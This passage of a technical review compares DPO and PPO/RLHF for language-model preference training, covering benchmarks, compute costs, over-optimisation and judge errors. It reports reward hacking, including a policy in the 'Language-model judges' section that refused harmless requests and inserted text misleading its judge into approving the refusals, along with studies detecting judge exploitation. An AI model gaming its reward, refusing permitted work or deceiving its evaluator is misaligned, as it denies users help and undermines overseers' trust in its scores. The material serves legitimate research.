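*Unpacking DPO and PPO* compared the methods on Tülu 2 13B, an open chat model built on Llama 2. The researchers ran DPO on each of five preference datasets. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs and used prompts from the same dataset for reinforcement learning. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs each, tested every model on 11 benchmarks in six categories, and averaged the category scores. Tülu 2 scored 56.8 before preference training.

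| Dataset | Source of the labels | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | Votes on a website | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Volunteers | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Human annotators | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | Language model | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO outscored DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The two methods scored about the same in the other two categories, factual knowledge and instruction-following, but PPO did better on AlpacaEval 2, by an average of 3.4 points.

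Only the coding gain appeared on every dataset. The safety gain came entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 and PPO to 79.4. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other. Much of the loss in truthfulness came from Nectar, but on UltraFeedback PPO was 2.2 points more truthful than DPO. PPO made the models far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain part of the gain in that category.

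A lead of 0.7 points is small. The same PPO set-up on UltraFeedback scored 62.2 in one of the paper's experiments and 61.7 in another, so differences of half a point may be noise. Still, if the methods were equally good, PPO would lead on all five datasets only about 3% of the time.

Even with the same labels, the two methods don't have the same resources, because PPO also trains on new responses. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes another method based on a reward model, makes this point about its own comparison with DPO. It argues that a fairer test would compare its method with PPO, using the same reward model and prompts and an equal budget for generating responses.

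### Changing the dataset and changing the judge

The choice of dataset mattered much more than the choice of method. When the researchers ran DPO on 14 datasets, the average scores ranged from 51.5 for Chatbot Arena 2024 to 61.0 for UltraFeedback. Safety accounts for 5.6 points of that 9.5-point gap. The researchers suggest that Chatbot Arena's volunteers tended to prefer more toxic responses.

The datasets behind this range also differ in their prompts, responses and size, so the range doesn't measure the effect of the judge. GPT-4 labelled all of UltraFeedback, but when DPO was trained on prompts from one UltraFeedback source at a time, its average varied from 56.7 to 58.9 depending on the source. The way the developer questions the judge matters too. Using GPT-4's single overall score for each response gave 60.3, while averaging its scores on separate qualities gave 61.0, a difference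 as large as PPO's average lead over DPO.

The experiments come closest to testing a change of judge with two datasets from AlpacaFarm, a project that simulates learning from human feedback. People labelled one and GPT-4 labelled the other. DPO moved the average score from 56.8 to 56.2 with the human labels and to 56.9 with GPT-4's. The GPT-4 labels led to scores 1.5 to 1.8 points higher on instruction-following, truthfulness and reasoning, but 1.2 points lower on safety. There were 19,465 GPT-4 pairs and only 9,686 human ones, so the extra data could explain the difference. The researchers didn't run PPO on either dataset, so the comparison gives no evidence on whether a change of judge affects the two methods differently.

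A stronger judge doesn't guarantee better training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an attempt to modernise the UltraFeedback procedure by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and using newer models to write the responses. DPO on the new pairs brought no gain and could do worse than DPO on the older dataset. The developers suspect that most of the newer models wrote good answers, which left too little contrast within each pair. They solved the problem by always including responses from weaker models and marking the worst response as rejected.

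Researchers often compare datasets using only DPO because it takes less compute. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) gives this reason for using DPO, and found that a smaller, curated mixture of datasets could outperform larger individual ones. Datasets may rank differently when used to train reward models, as the pairs from large and small Qwen models showed.

### Dialogue, safety and code

Also in 2024, Xu and colleagues found a clearer advantage for PPO, using their improved version of the algorithm. They trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and scored its answers with a reward model they had not used in training. DPO scored 0.611 and PPO 0.718. Iterative DPO, which used fresh responses labelled by a reward model, scored 0.678, closing a little over 60% of the gap. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO's answers won 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties.

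On SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, the gap was much wider. The starting model, fine-tuned on general instructions, gave safe answers 41.6% of the time. PPO raised this to 99.5%, but DPO only to 55.4%. The table shows how much changes to the data helped DPO. Each row adds one change to the row above, and higher helpfulness scores are better.

| DPO training | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
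|---|---|---|
| From the general model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| After further fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |

The first change reduced the mismatch between the model and the dataset. Removing pairs with matching safety labels made the model safer, which fits the earlier finding that DPO on two refusals can make refusal less likely. But pairs of two safe responses carried most of the information about helpfulness, so removing them also made the model less helpful. PPO needed no filtering and, with the same extra fine-tuning, gave safe answers 99.6% of the time with a helpfulness score of 4.47. Iterative DPO became just as safe, but its helpfulness score stayed around −3.

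The methods differed most in the code experiments, but these are weak evidence about training on a judge's labels because automatic tests supplied the feedback. On CodeContest, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. The supervised model solved 15.2% of the test problems, PPO 22.4%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. After one pass over the data, the DPO model often wrote meaningless code.

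PPO's advantage in coding also depended on model size. On introductory APPS problems, it improved the 34-billion-parameter model from the ablation, but a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 30.0% to 29.4%. Iterative DPO made both models worse, possibly because of how Xu and colleagues made the pairs. They sampled only five programs per problem, and when all five were wrong, they used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response. In the later experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, DPO on fresh samples did about as well as GRPO in mathematics, so the DPO loss itself can work with this kind of feedback.

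Rafailov and colleagues had reported the opposite in 2023, when they introduced DPO. In their experiments, DPO matched or beat PPO on summarisation and dialogue. A weak reward model probably limited PPO, but this can't be the whole explanation, because DPO beat even PPO trained with the true reward in a simpler test of writing positive film reviews. The PPO implementation probably mattered as well, since Xu's ablation showed how much worse a basic version can perform.

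### What a larger reward model adds

A developer who uses RLHF can train a larger reward model on the same labels, which is not possible with DPO. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* tested this with reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters and a policy of 13 billion. It also tested a mixture of six datasets with 259,851 pairs, about four times as many as in UltraFeedback.

The table shows three measures of the benefit. RewardBench scores a reward model by how accurately it ranks pairs of responses. The best-of-16 column gives the improvement when the reward model picks one of 16 responses from the untrained policy. The last two columns give results after PPO. GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics.

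| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

With the UltraFeedback labels, the larger reward model raised the GSM8K score by five points but the overall average by only 0.6. The reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average. Best-of-16 results predicted policy performance better than RewardBench scores did, but they showed a much larger improvement than PPO produced. These results agree with the later work on reward variance, which found that accuracy alone doesn't make a reward model effective for training a policy.

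The larger reward models were more useful when the prompts matched the task. PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. These prompts needed no preference labels, whereas DPO needs a labelled pair of responses for each prompt. The benefit didn't extend to a general mixture of prompts, as adding mathematics and coding prompts to UltraFeedback's lowered the overall average from 62.8 to 62.4. PPO with the smaller reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse on GSM8K when the prompts came from outside that dataset, perhaps because the reward model generalised poorly to them.

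### A newer comparison with mixed results

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compared DPO with direct optimisation of a reward on HH-RLHF, using models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The table gives each trained model's win rate against the original instruction-following model of its family, excluding ties.

| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 79.0% | 50.1% |
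| DPO from the original model | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| DPO after supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Direct reward from the original model | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| Direct reward after supervised fine-tuning | 73.8% | 75.9% |

After supervised fine-tuning, DPO did better on Qwen and direct reward did much better on Gemma. The starting point mattered most for DPO on Qwen, which lost slightly to the original model without supervised fine-tuning and won by a large margin with it, though supervised fine-tuning alone had already produced most of that gain. DPO seems to have changed Gemma very little when it started from the original model, since 507 of the 800 comparisons were ties. Each trained model was compared only with the original, so the table doesn't show how often one method would beat the other in a direct comparison. The results suggest that a ranking of the methods on one model family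 may not hold for another.

### Memory, time and tuning

RLHF takes more computing resources than DPO, mainly because it uses more networks and generates responses during training. The table compares the two methods for a fixed set of labels. The memory figures are rough estimates for networks of 13 billion parameters, assuming 16 bytes per parameter for a network being trained with the Adam optimiser and two bytes for a frozen one. They exclude memory for intermediate results and text generation.

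| Cost | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Networks in memory | Two, or one with stored reference probabilities | Four for PPO, three for GRPO |
| Estimated memory | 234 GB, or 208 GB | 468 GB for PPO, 260 GB for GRPO |
| Training time in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | 9 hours | About 3 days for PPO, and 10 hours for the reward model |
| Time spent generating responses | None | More than 95% of PPO's training time |
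| Judge calls | One set of labels | The same set |

PPO took about eight times as long as DPO, on at least as much hardware. To speed it up, the researchers generated responses for 512 prompts at a time instead of 64. This cut the training time from 60 hours to 12, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost level with DPO's 61.0. Generating four responses per prompt, for 256 prompts at a time, raised the score to 61.4 but took 32 hours. At least in this experiment, PPO kept its full advantage only in the slowest setup, which generated fresh responses before every update.

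Generation takes even more computing when models reason at length. Responses in *Olmo 3*'s reinforcement learning averaged more than 10,000 tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the developers used 20 machines to generate responses and eight to train. In a typical run, a step took about 1,000 seconds, and the training machines worked for only 125 of them. Better software raised generation speed in a benchmark from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second, but required significant engineering work.

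Reinforcement learning requires infrastructure that offline DPO does not. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) lists what reinforcement learning with automatic checks needs beyond the training code: a system for generating responses, a way to check them, software to coordinate the machines, and repeated transfers of the updated weights to the machines that generate responses. The transfers are harder for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, because the best arrangement of the weights for training differs from the best one for generation.

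Reinforcement learning can cost far more in computing than DPO. After the first release of Olmo 3, the developers continued their best reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. At their price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $226,000. A DPO run for the same model took at most 18 hours on 64 GPUs and would cost about $2,300 at the same price. The two stages used different data and had different purposes, so this isn't a like-for-like comparison. The longer run also raised the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 47.6% to 68.1%.

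Both methods need the same number of judge calls when they use the same labels. Melikidze and colleagues found that choosing the pairs carefully can reduce the number of labels DPO needs, but their selection method still requires generating many candidate responses to each prompt.

DPO is also easier to tune. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the DPO settings used for Zephyr worked well across varied datasets, but PPO's best KL coefficient changed with the reward model. With PPO, more than one pass over the prompts sometimes made training collapse, and repeated passes over each batch made it unstable. DPO still needs some care. *Olmo 3* tested several learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO and found that stopping early was important. It experimented less with reinforcement learning because the runs were too long and expensive to test every combination of data and settings.

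### How open models combine the two methods

Recent open models are often trained with both DPO and reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, describes supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main parts of a typical modern training recipe. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, was trained in that order, as were Olmo 3's reasoning model and ordinary chat model.

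The developers tested whether the reasoning model's DPO stage was worth keeping. The table shows average scores for the 7-billion-parameter version, from one run of each recipe with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 70.1 |
| DPO | 72.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

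Running DPO before reinforcement learning gave the best average result. On some tasks that reinforcement learning targeted directly, starting from the DPO model or the supervised model led to similar results. On others, such as chat, the DPO model started ahead and stayed ahead. *Olmo 3* suggests a possible reason why DPO is a good starting point. Given up to 32 attempts at a competition mathematics problem, the DPO model was more likely than the supervised one to find a correct answer. Reinforcement learning can then make those occasional successes more frequent.

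DPO also improved an early model using responses that no longer helped as demonstrations. The model's average score was 70.3 before either method was applied. Further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered it to 64.5, while DPO on the same responses, paired with much worse ones, raised it from 70.3 to 72.9.

In the chat model, the two stages improved different abilities. These are the scores of the 32-billion-parameter version after each stage:

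| Benchmark | Supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO produced the whole gain in chat, and reinforcement learning then reduced that gain by about ten points. Reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement in competition mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

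Olmo 3's recipe doesn't compare RLHF with DPO, because its DPO and reinforcement learning stages use different feedback. The DPO stage uses preference pairs, some labelled by GPT-4.1. In the reinforcement learning stage, programs check mathematics, code and precise instructions, while a language model scores chat responses directly from 0 to 1. Chat makes up about a fifth of the prompts for the reasoning model and 29% for the chat model. Neither stage trains a separate reward model on preference pairs. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, used GRPO to train on preferences as well.

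*Limite 1B*, a November 2026 report on a small open model, describes a similar sequence with more steps. Its developers first trained the model to imitate a stronger one, then ran a short DPO stage, followed by three reinforcement learning runs with brief rounds of supervised fine-tuning in between. They considered it important for the model to train on its own responses, which it had never done before this stage. To limit the cost, they used high learning rates and relatively few updates in the reinforcement learning runs, and used supervised fine-tuning to introduce new abilities.

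## Over-optimisation with and without a reward model

Under either method, longer training can make a policy worse. The policy fits a preference signal learned from a limited number of labels, and beyond some point a closer fit no longer improves its responses. Researchers call training past this point over-optimisation. They often explain it by Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

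### How a policy comes to exploit a reward model's errors

Every reward model makes errors, so a policy that favours high-scoring responses favours both the good ones and the overrated ones. Suppose that true quality $X$ and the error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed around zero. Among responses with a score of $s$, the average true quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

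If quality and error vary equally, half of any increase in the score is an increase in quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that this kind of error makes true quality rise more slowly than the score but cannot make quality fall.

Answer quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy changes. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length. The policy then writes increasingly long answers, eventually longer than any in the data. The score keeps rising even though the extra length no longer helps the reader.

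### The rise and fall of the true score

Measuring this effect takes far more judgements of quality than people could cheaply provide. Gao and colleagues therefore used a fixed 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the judge, and treated its score as the true, or "gold", score. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model, by PPO without a KL penalty or by best-of-n selection, and tracked the gold score.

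The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficients differ between the two formulas, but in both, $a$ reflects the initial gain and $b$ the growing damage from errors. (The paper calls them alpha and beta, but this report uses beta only for the KL coefficient.) Choosing the best of $n$ responses gives a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the best of 1,000 has a $d$ of about 2.4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

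Setting the derivatives to zero gives a peak at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The gain disappears at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also needs much more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare optimisation methods. At equal scores from the small reward model, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

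Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ under both methods. For reinforcement learning, $a$ hardly depended on reward model size, so a larger reward model mainly made the peak later and higher. Policy size made less difference. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than a smaller one but peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

One question in the experiments was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers that best-of-n selected using a reward model with 12 million parameters.

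| Responses sampled | Selected answer | Small model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. The example also shows a limit of the set-up, because the gold model scored the pothole above the correct answer, the sponge. The experiment measures how far a policy departs from the gold model's preferences, but not any further gap between those preferences and what people want.

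### How much more labels help

More labels raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Repeating the same data didn't help. Four passes over 2,000 pairs gave a loss of 0.684 on held-out pairs, compared with 0.655 for one pass over 8,000 pairs and 0.693 for guessing.

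Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a formula for the effect of labels. They treat the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

$p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the expected best of $m$ normal draws grows only as the square root of $\log m$. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, increasing it further can't improve the guarantee and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the number of labels raises that limit by about 0.69.

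To test the formula, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its labels. For the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, the peak gold score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for $\sqrt{M}$. Plain $\log M$ fit almost as well, at 0.990, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ was significantly better than $\log M$ only with larger reward models. The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The experiments also selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy. Because reinforcement learning uses KL less efficiently, the results don't establish $\log(pM)$ as a limit for PPO.

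### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its policies also get worse with too much optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method whose loss reaches zero once the chosen response leads by a fixed margin, and tried seven values of beta for each combination of model size and method. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the models' win rates replaced the gold score.

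Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under loose constraints, most runs peaked about 25% of the way through the first pass over the data. The decline began before the policy had seen any pair twice, so repeated training on the same examples didn't cause it.

The smallest model moved furthest from the reference model and began to degrade almost immediately. The largest was less prone to over-optimisation and showed little or none with IPO. DPO and SLiC also produced the rise and fall on a second dataset, HH-RLHF, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

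Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about equally well. The fit therefore shows that the curves look alike but gives little information about whether they have the same cause.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared training with and without a separate model more directly. An 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled four datasets. The researchers then trained policies with the IPO loss, either offline on those labels or online on fresh responses. A smaller preference model, trained on the same labels, judged the fresh responses.

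Both the online and offline policies improved and then deteriorated. The online policies reached higher peaks on all four datasets, although the researchers had tuned only the offline runs. Gao's warning about using KL to compare methods doesn't apply to this comparison of peaks. Training offline on the online run's pairs, in random order, helped little except on one dataset. The online advantage therefore usually depended on training on responses at the stage when the policy generated them.

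### Length as a shortcut

Rafailov and colleagues also examined whether DPO policies learn simple features in place of quality. For responses that each policy wrote to new prompts, they fitted the log ratio behind the implicit reward to length alone:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \gamma\, |y| + \text{error}$$

Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones. It also explained more when a tight constraint kept the policy close to the reference model. The researchers suggest that a policy relies more on simple features, such as length, when it has little capacity or is tightly constrained.

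Length can't explain the whole decline in quality, because its influence was greatest under tight constraints, while quality fell under loose ones. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still over-optimised when a length penalty was added to its training, perhaps even more than without it. Other shortcuts may remain after a developer controls for length.

### How the mechanisms differ

In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores new responses at every step. If the policy happens to write something the reward model overrates, the update makes similar responses more common, so training is in effect a search for the reward model's errors. In Tang's experiments, the smaller preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from its training data, which helps explain the eventual decline.

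Offline DPO never scores a new response, so it can't search for errors the way RLHF does. Its weakness is that the loss doesn't constrain the probabilities of unjudged responses. In RLHF, an overrated response does no harm until the policy starts to write it, but in DPO a response's implicit reward is the change in its probability, so a policy that overrates a response is already writing it more often.

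Rafailov and colleagues showed this with a small network that chose one of three actions three times in a row, so there were 27 possible sequences. They first trained it to imitate three sequences, then gave it a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, often concentrating it on a few of them. Repeated DPO runs gave noticeably different results, as expected if many policies fit the label equally well. Because it used only one pair, the test exaggerates the shortage of data in real preference datasets.

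DPO does contain some restraint, but it weakens as the policy moves. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, show this by expanding the loss around the start of training. Let $\rho$ be the chosen response's log ratio minus the rejected one's. For DPO,

$$\mathcal{L} \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho] + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$$

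The middle term widens the gap between the two responses, and the last term limits it. If the current policy wrote both responses, the last term pushes the policy in the same direction as a KL penalty would. If the responses are older, this is approximately true only while the policy is close to the reference model. Once the policy has moved further away, the last term can lower the probability of both responses in the data, which raises the probability of responses outside the data.

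Nguyen and colleagues correct for this by weighting each pair by the ratio of the current policy's probability of writing the two responses to the reference model's. Pairs that the policy would no longer write therefore count for less. The method caps the weights because they can become extreme. They report less over-optimisation than with ordinary DPO, especially at low beta. The correction requires no new samples, but it can't add information about responses missing from the dataset.

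### Language-model judges as rewards

Replacing the reward model with a language-model judge doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated Gao's design in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), using gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. They trained Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then used those models' scores as rewards for GRPO.

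Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Policies trained against them eventually received almost the maximum score from the training judge, while their gold scores collapsed. Increasing the judge from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters delayed the collapse and raised the peak gold score, but neither the larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented the collapse.

Other judges were trained on the gold judge's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. Policies trained against these judges kept improving by the gold score. But when the researchers read the outputs of a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters, they found that it was refusing harmless requests and adding text that misled the judge into approving the refusals. The same policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In this case the gold score rose because of over-optimisation,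 which Gao's curves could not have shown.

The judges' agreement with the gold judge on fixed responses did not predict this difference. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately had an agreement of 87.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect, while a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had 85.9.

### Warning signs

Training metrics are poor guides to over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the reward keeps rising after quality has peaked. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no correlation between the implicit reward's accuracy and the policy's win rate. For IPO they found a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Training loss was no more useful. Tang and colleagues found that online policies ranked the dataset's pairs correctly less than half the time, yet wrote better responses than offline policies that ranked 60% to 70%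 correctly.

| Possible warning sign | Reward model or judge with reinforcement learning | Offline DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Reward rises even as quality falls | Loss and accuracy do not track quality |
| KL divergence | Can be estimated from training samples | Requires extra samples from checkpoints |
| Chosen responses' probability | Not part of the training signal | Often falls during useful training too |
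| Score from a separate judge | Useful unless both judges share a weakness | Useful, but requires extra samples |
| Features of high-scoring outputs | Visible in training logs | Requires extra samples |

Reinforcement learning thus produces the evidence a developer needs as a by-product, whereas a DPO developer has to stop and generate it.

Training logs are most useful when the developer knows what to look for. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created runs with a known exploitable feature by adding a bonus for one irrelevant feature to a language-model judge's score. They dated the start of exploitation to when the gap between the scores with and without the bonus was widening and the share of high-scoring outputs with the feature was also growing.

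Exploitation appeared in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to occur in good answers, because ordinary training then made that feature more common. In practice, a developer has no score free of the judge's flaws for comparison, so Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for the start of exploitation using only the prompts, outputs and scores in the log.

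An audit can also give a warning before training starts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied judges that check mathematical answers against a reference and sometimes accept empty or meaningless ones. For each type of bad answer, they multiplied the rate at which the starting policy produced it by the rate at which the judge accepted it. With 256 responses per step, a type that makes up 4% of responses and is accepted half the time earns about five undeserved rewards per step, while one that makes up 0.5% and is accepted 90% of the time earns about one.

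In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest product. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of them. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one pattern by rule, and the policies exploited another. In three of those runs, it was the remaining pattern with the highest product.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, because GRPO calculates a response's advantage relative to the scores of the rest of its group. If the judge accepts one response out of eight, that response has an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each has an advantage of about 0.5. The original policy almost never produced the patterns, so the researchers had to plant them through fine-tuning. A run without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The audit is therefore better evidence about which flaw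 a policy will find first than about how often policies find one.

### Remedies

Early stopping is the simplest remedy and works with either method. The developer saves checkpoints, has a judge compare samples from each, and keeps the best. For DPO with a low beta, saving needs to start well before the end of the first pass through the data. The judge should differ from the one used in training, and the developer still needs to read samples, because Liu's policies misled two judges that were not used to train them.

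Raising beta is another remedy. In Gao's experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, because the score depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. Under either method, too high a beta prevents useful changes as well as harmful ones. Finding the best value takes several runs, whereas early stopping can use checkpoints from a single run.

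Reward ensembles address reward-model errors directly by scoring each response with several models. Suppose three reward models give one response scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 0.4, and another 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. The first response has the higher average, but a cautious developer could compare the lowest scores and prefer the second. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or similarly cautious methods reduced over-optimisation. In one of them, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it. An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. Offline DPO has no reward scores to combine during training, but an ensemble could label new pairs for online DPO.

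Fresh labels correct the signal where the policy now is. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by dividing a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

The formula implies that, at the distance where a single round would peak, two rounds increase the gain by 69% and four rounds by 139%. It assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances of the rounds add together, neither of which the researchers tested. It also becomes unrealistic for very short rounds, because the original formula has an infinite slope at zero.

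Iterative DPO gives the same opportunity to correct errors if the judge labels each round's responses. Generating new responses without getting new labels from the judge is less reliable. Tang's online policies trained on new responses at every step, but a fixed preference model labelled all the responses, and those policies also eventually got worse.

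## How the judge's errors and biases pass through each method

A fault in a trained policy can come from the labels or from training. If a policy writes needlessly long answers, the judge may have preferred long answers. In that case, switching from DPO to RLHF is unlikely to help, and the developer needs to change the judge or give it better instructions. Alternatively, the judge may have been indifferent to length, and the reward model or policy may have learned to rely on length because it was an easy way to fit the labels.

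*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) gives a clear example of training adding a bias towards longer responses that was not in the labels. The researchers trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses in some pairs. With half the pairs swapped, the labels contain no information about quality or length. Yet the correlation between a response's score and its length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for models trained on clean labels.

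Training can also correct errors. Lee and colleagues' reward model agreed with people more often than the judge did, even though it had learned from that judge's labels. But in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, DPO made two models less safe although no label favoured compliance over refusal.

### Random errors

If a judge reverses a share $\varepsilon$ of its labels at random, a preference probability of $p$ appears in the data as

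$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the better response still wins most of its comparisons, but by a smaller margin. With 20% of labels reversed, a response preferred 95% of the time appears to be preferred 77% of the time, and the best-fitting gap between the scores falls from 2.9 to 1.2. Given unlimited labels, both methods would therefore move the policy in the right direction, but less far.

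Real datasets usually contain each comparison only once, so a flexible model can also memorise the wrong labels. Both losses encourage this because they give the most weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Once the model scores the better response three points higher, a reversed label gets about 20 times as much weight as a correct one.

Reward models nonetheless tolerate random errors well when accuracy is the measure. In *Aligning to Illusions*, swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, and the DeBERTa model stayed above 61% with 30% swapped. The gaps between scores shrank steadily, as the formula predicts. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found the same loss of confidence. On UltraFeedback, the clean labels had made the reward model overconfident, and reversing 30% of them cut its calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, from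 0.183 to 0.086.

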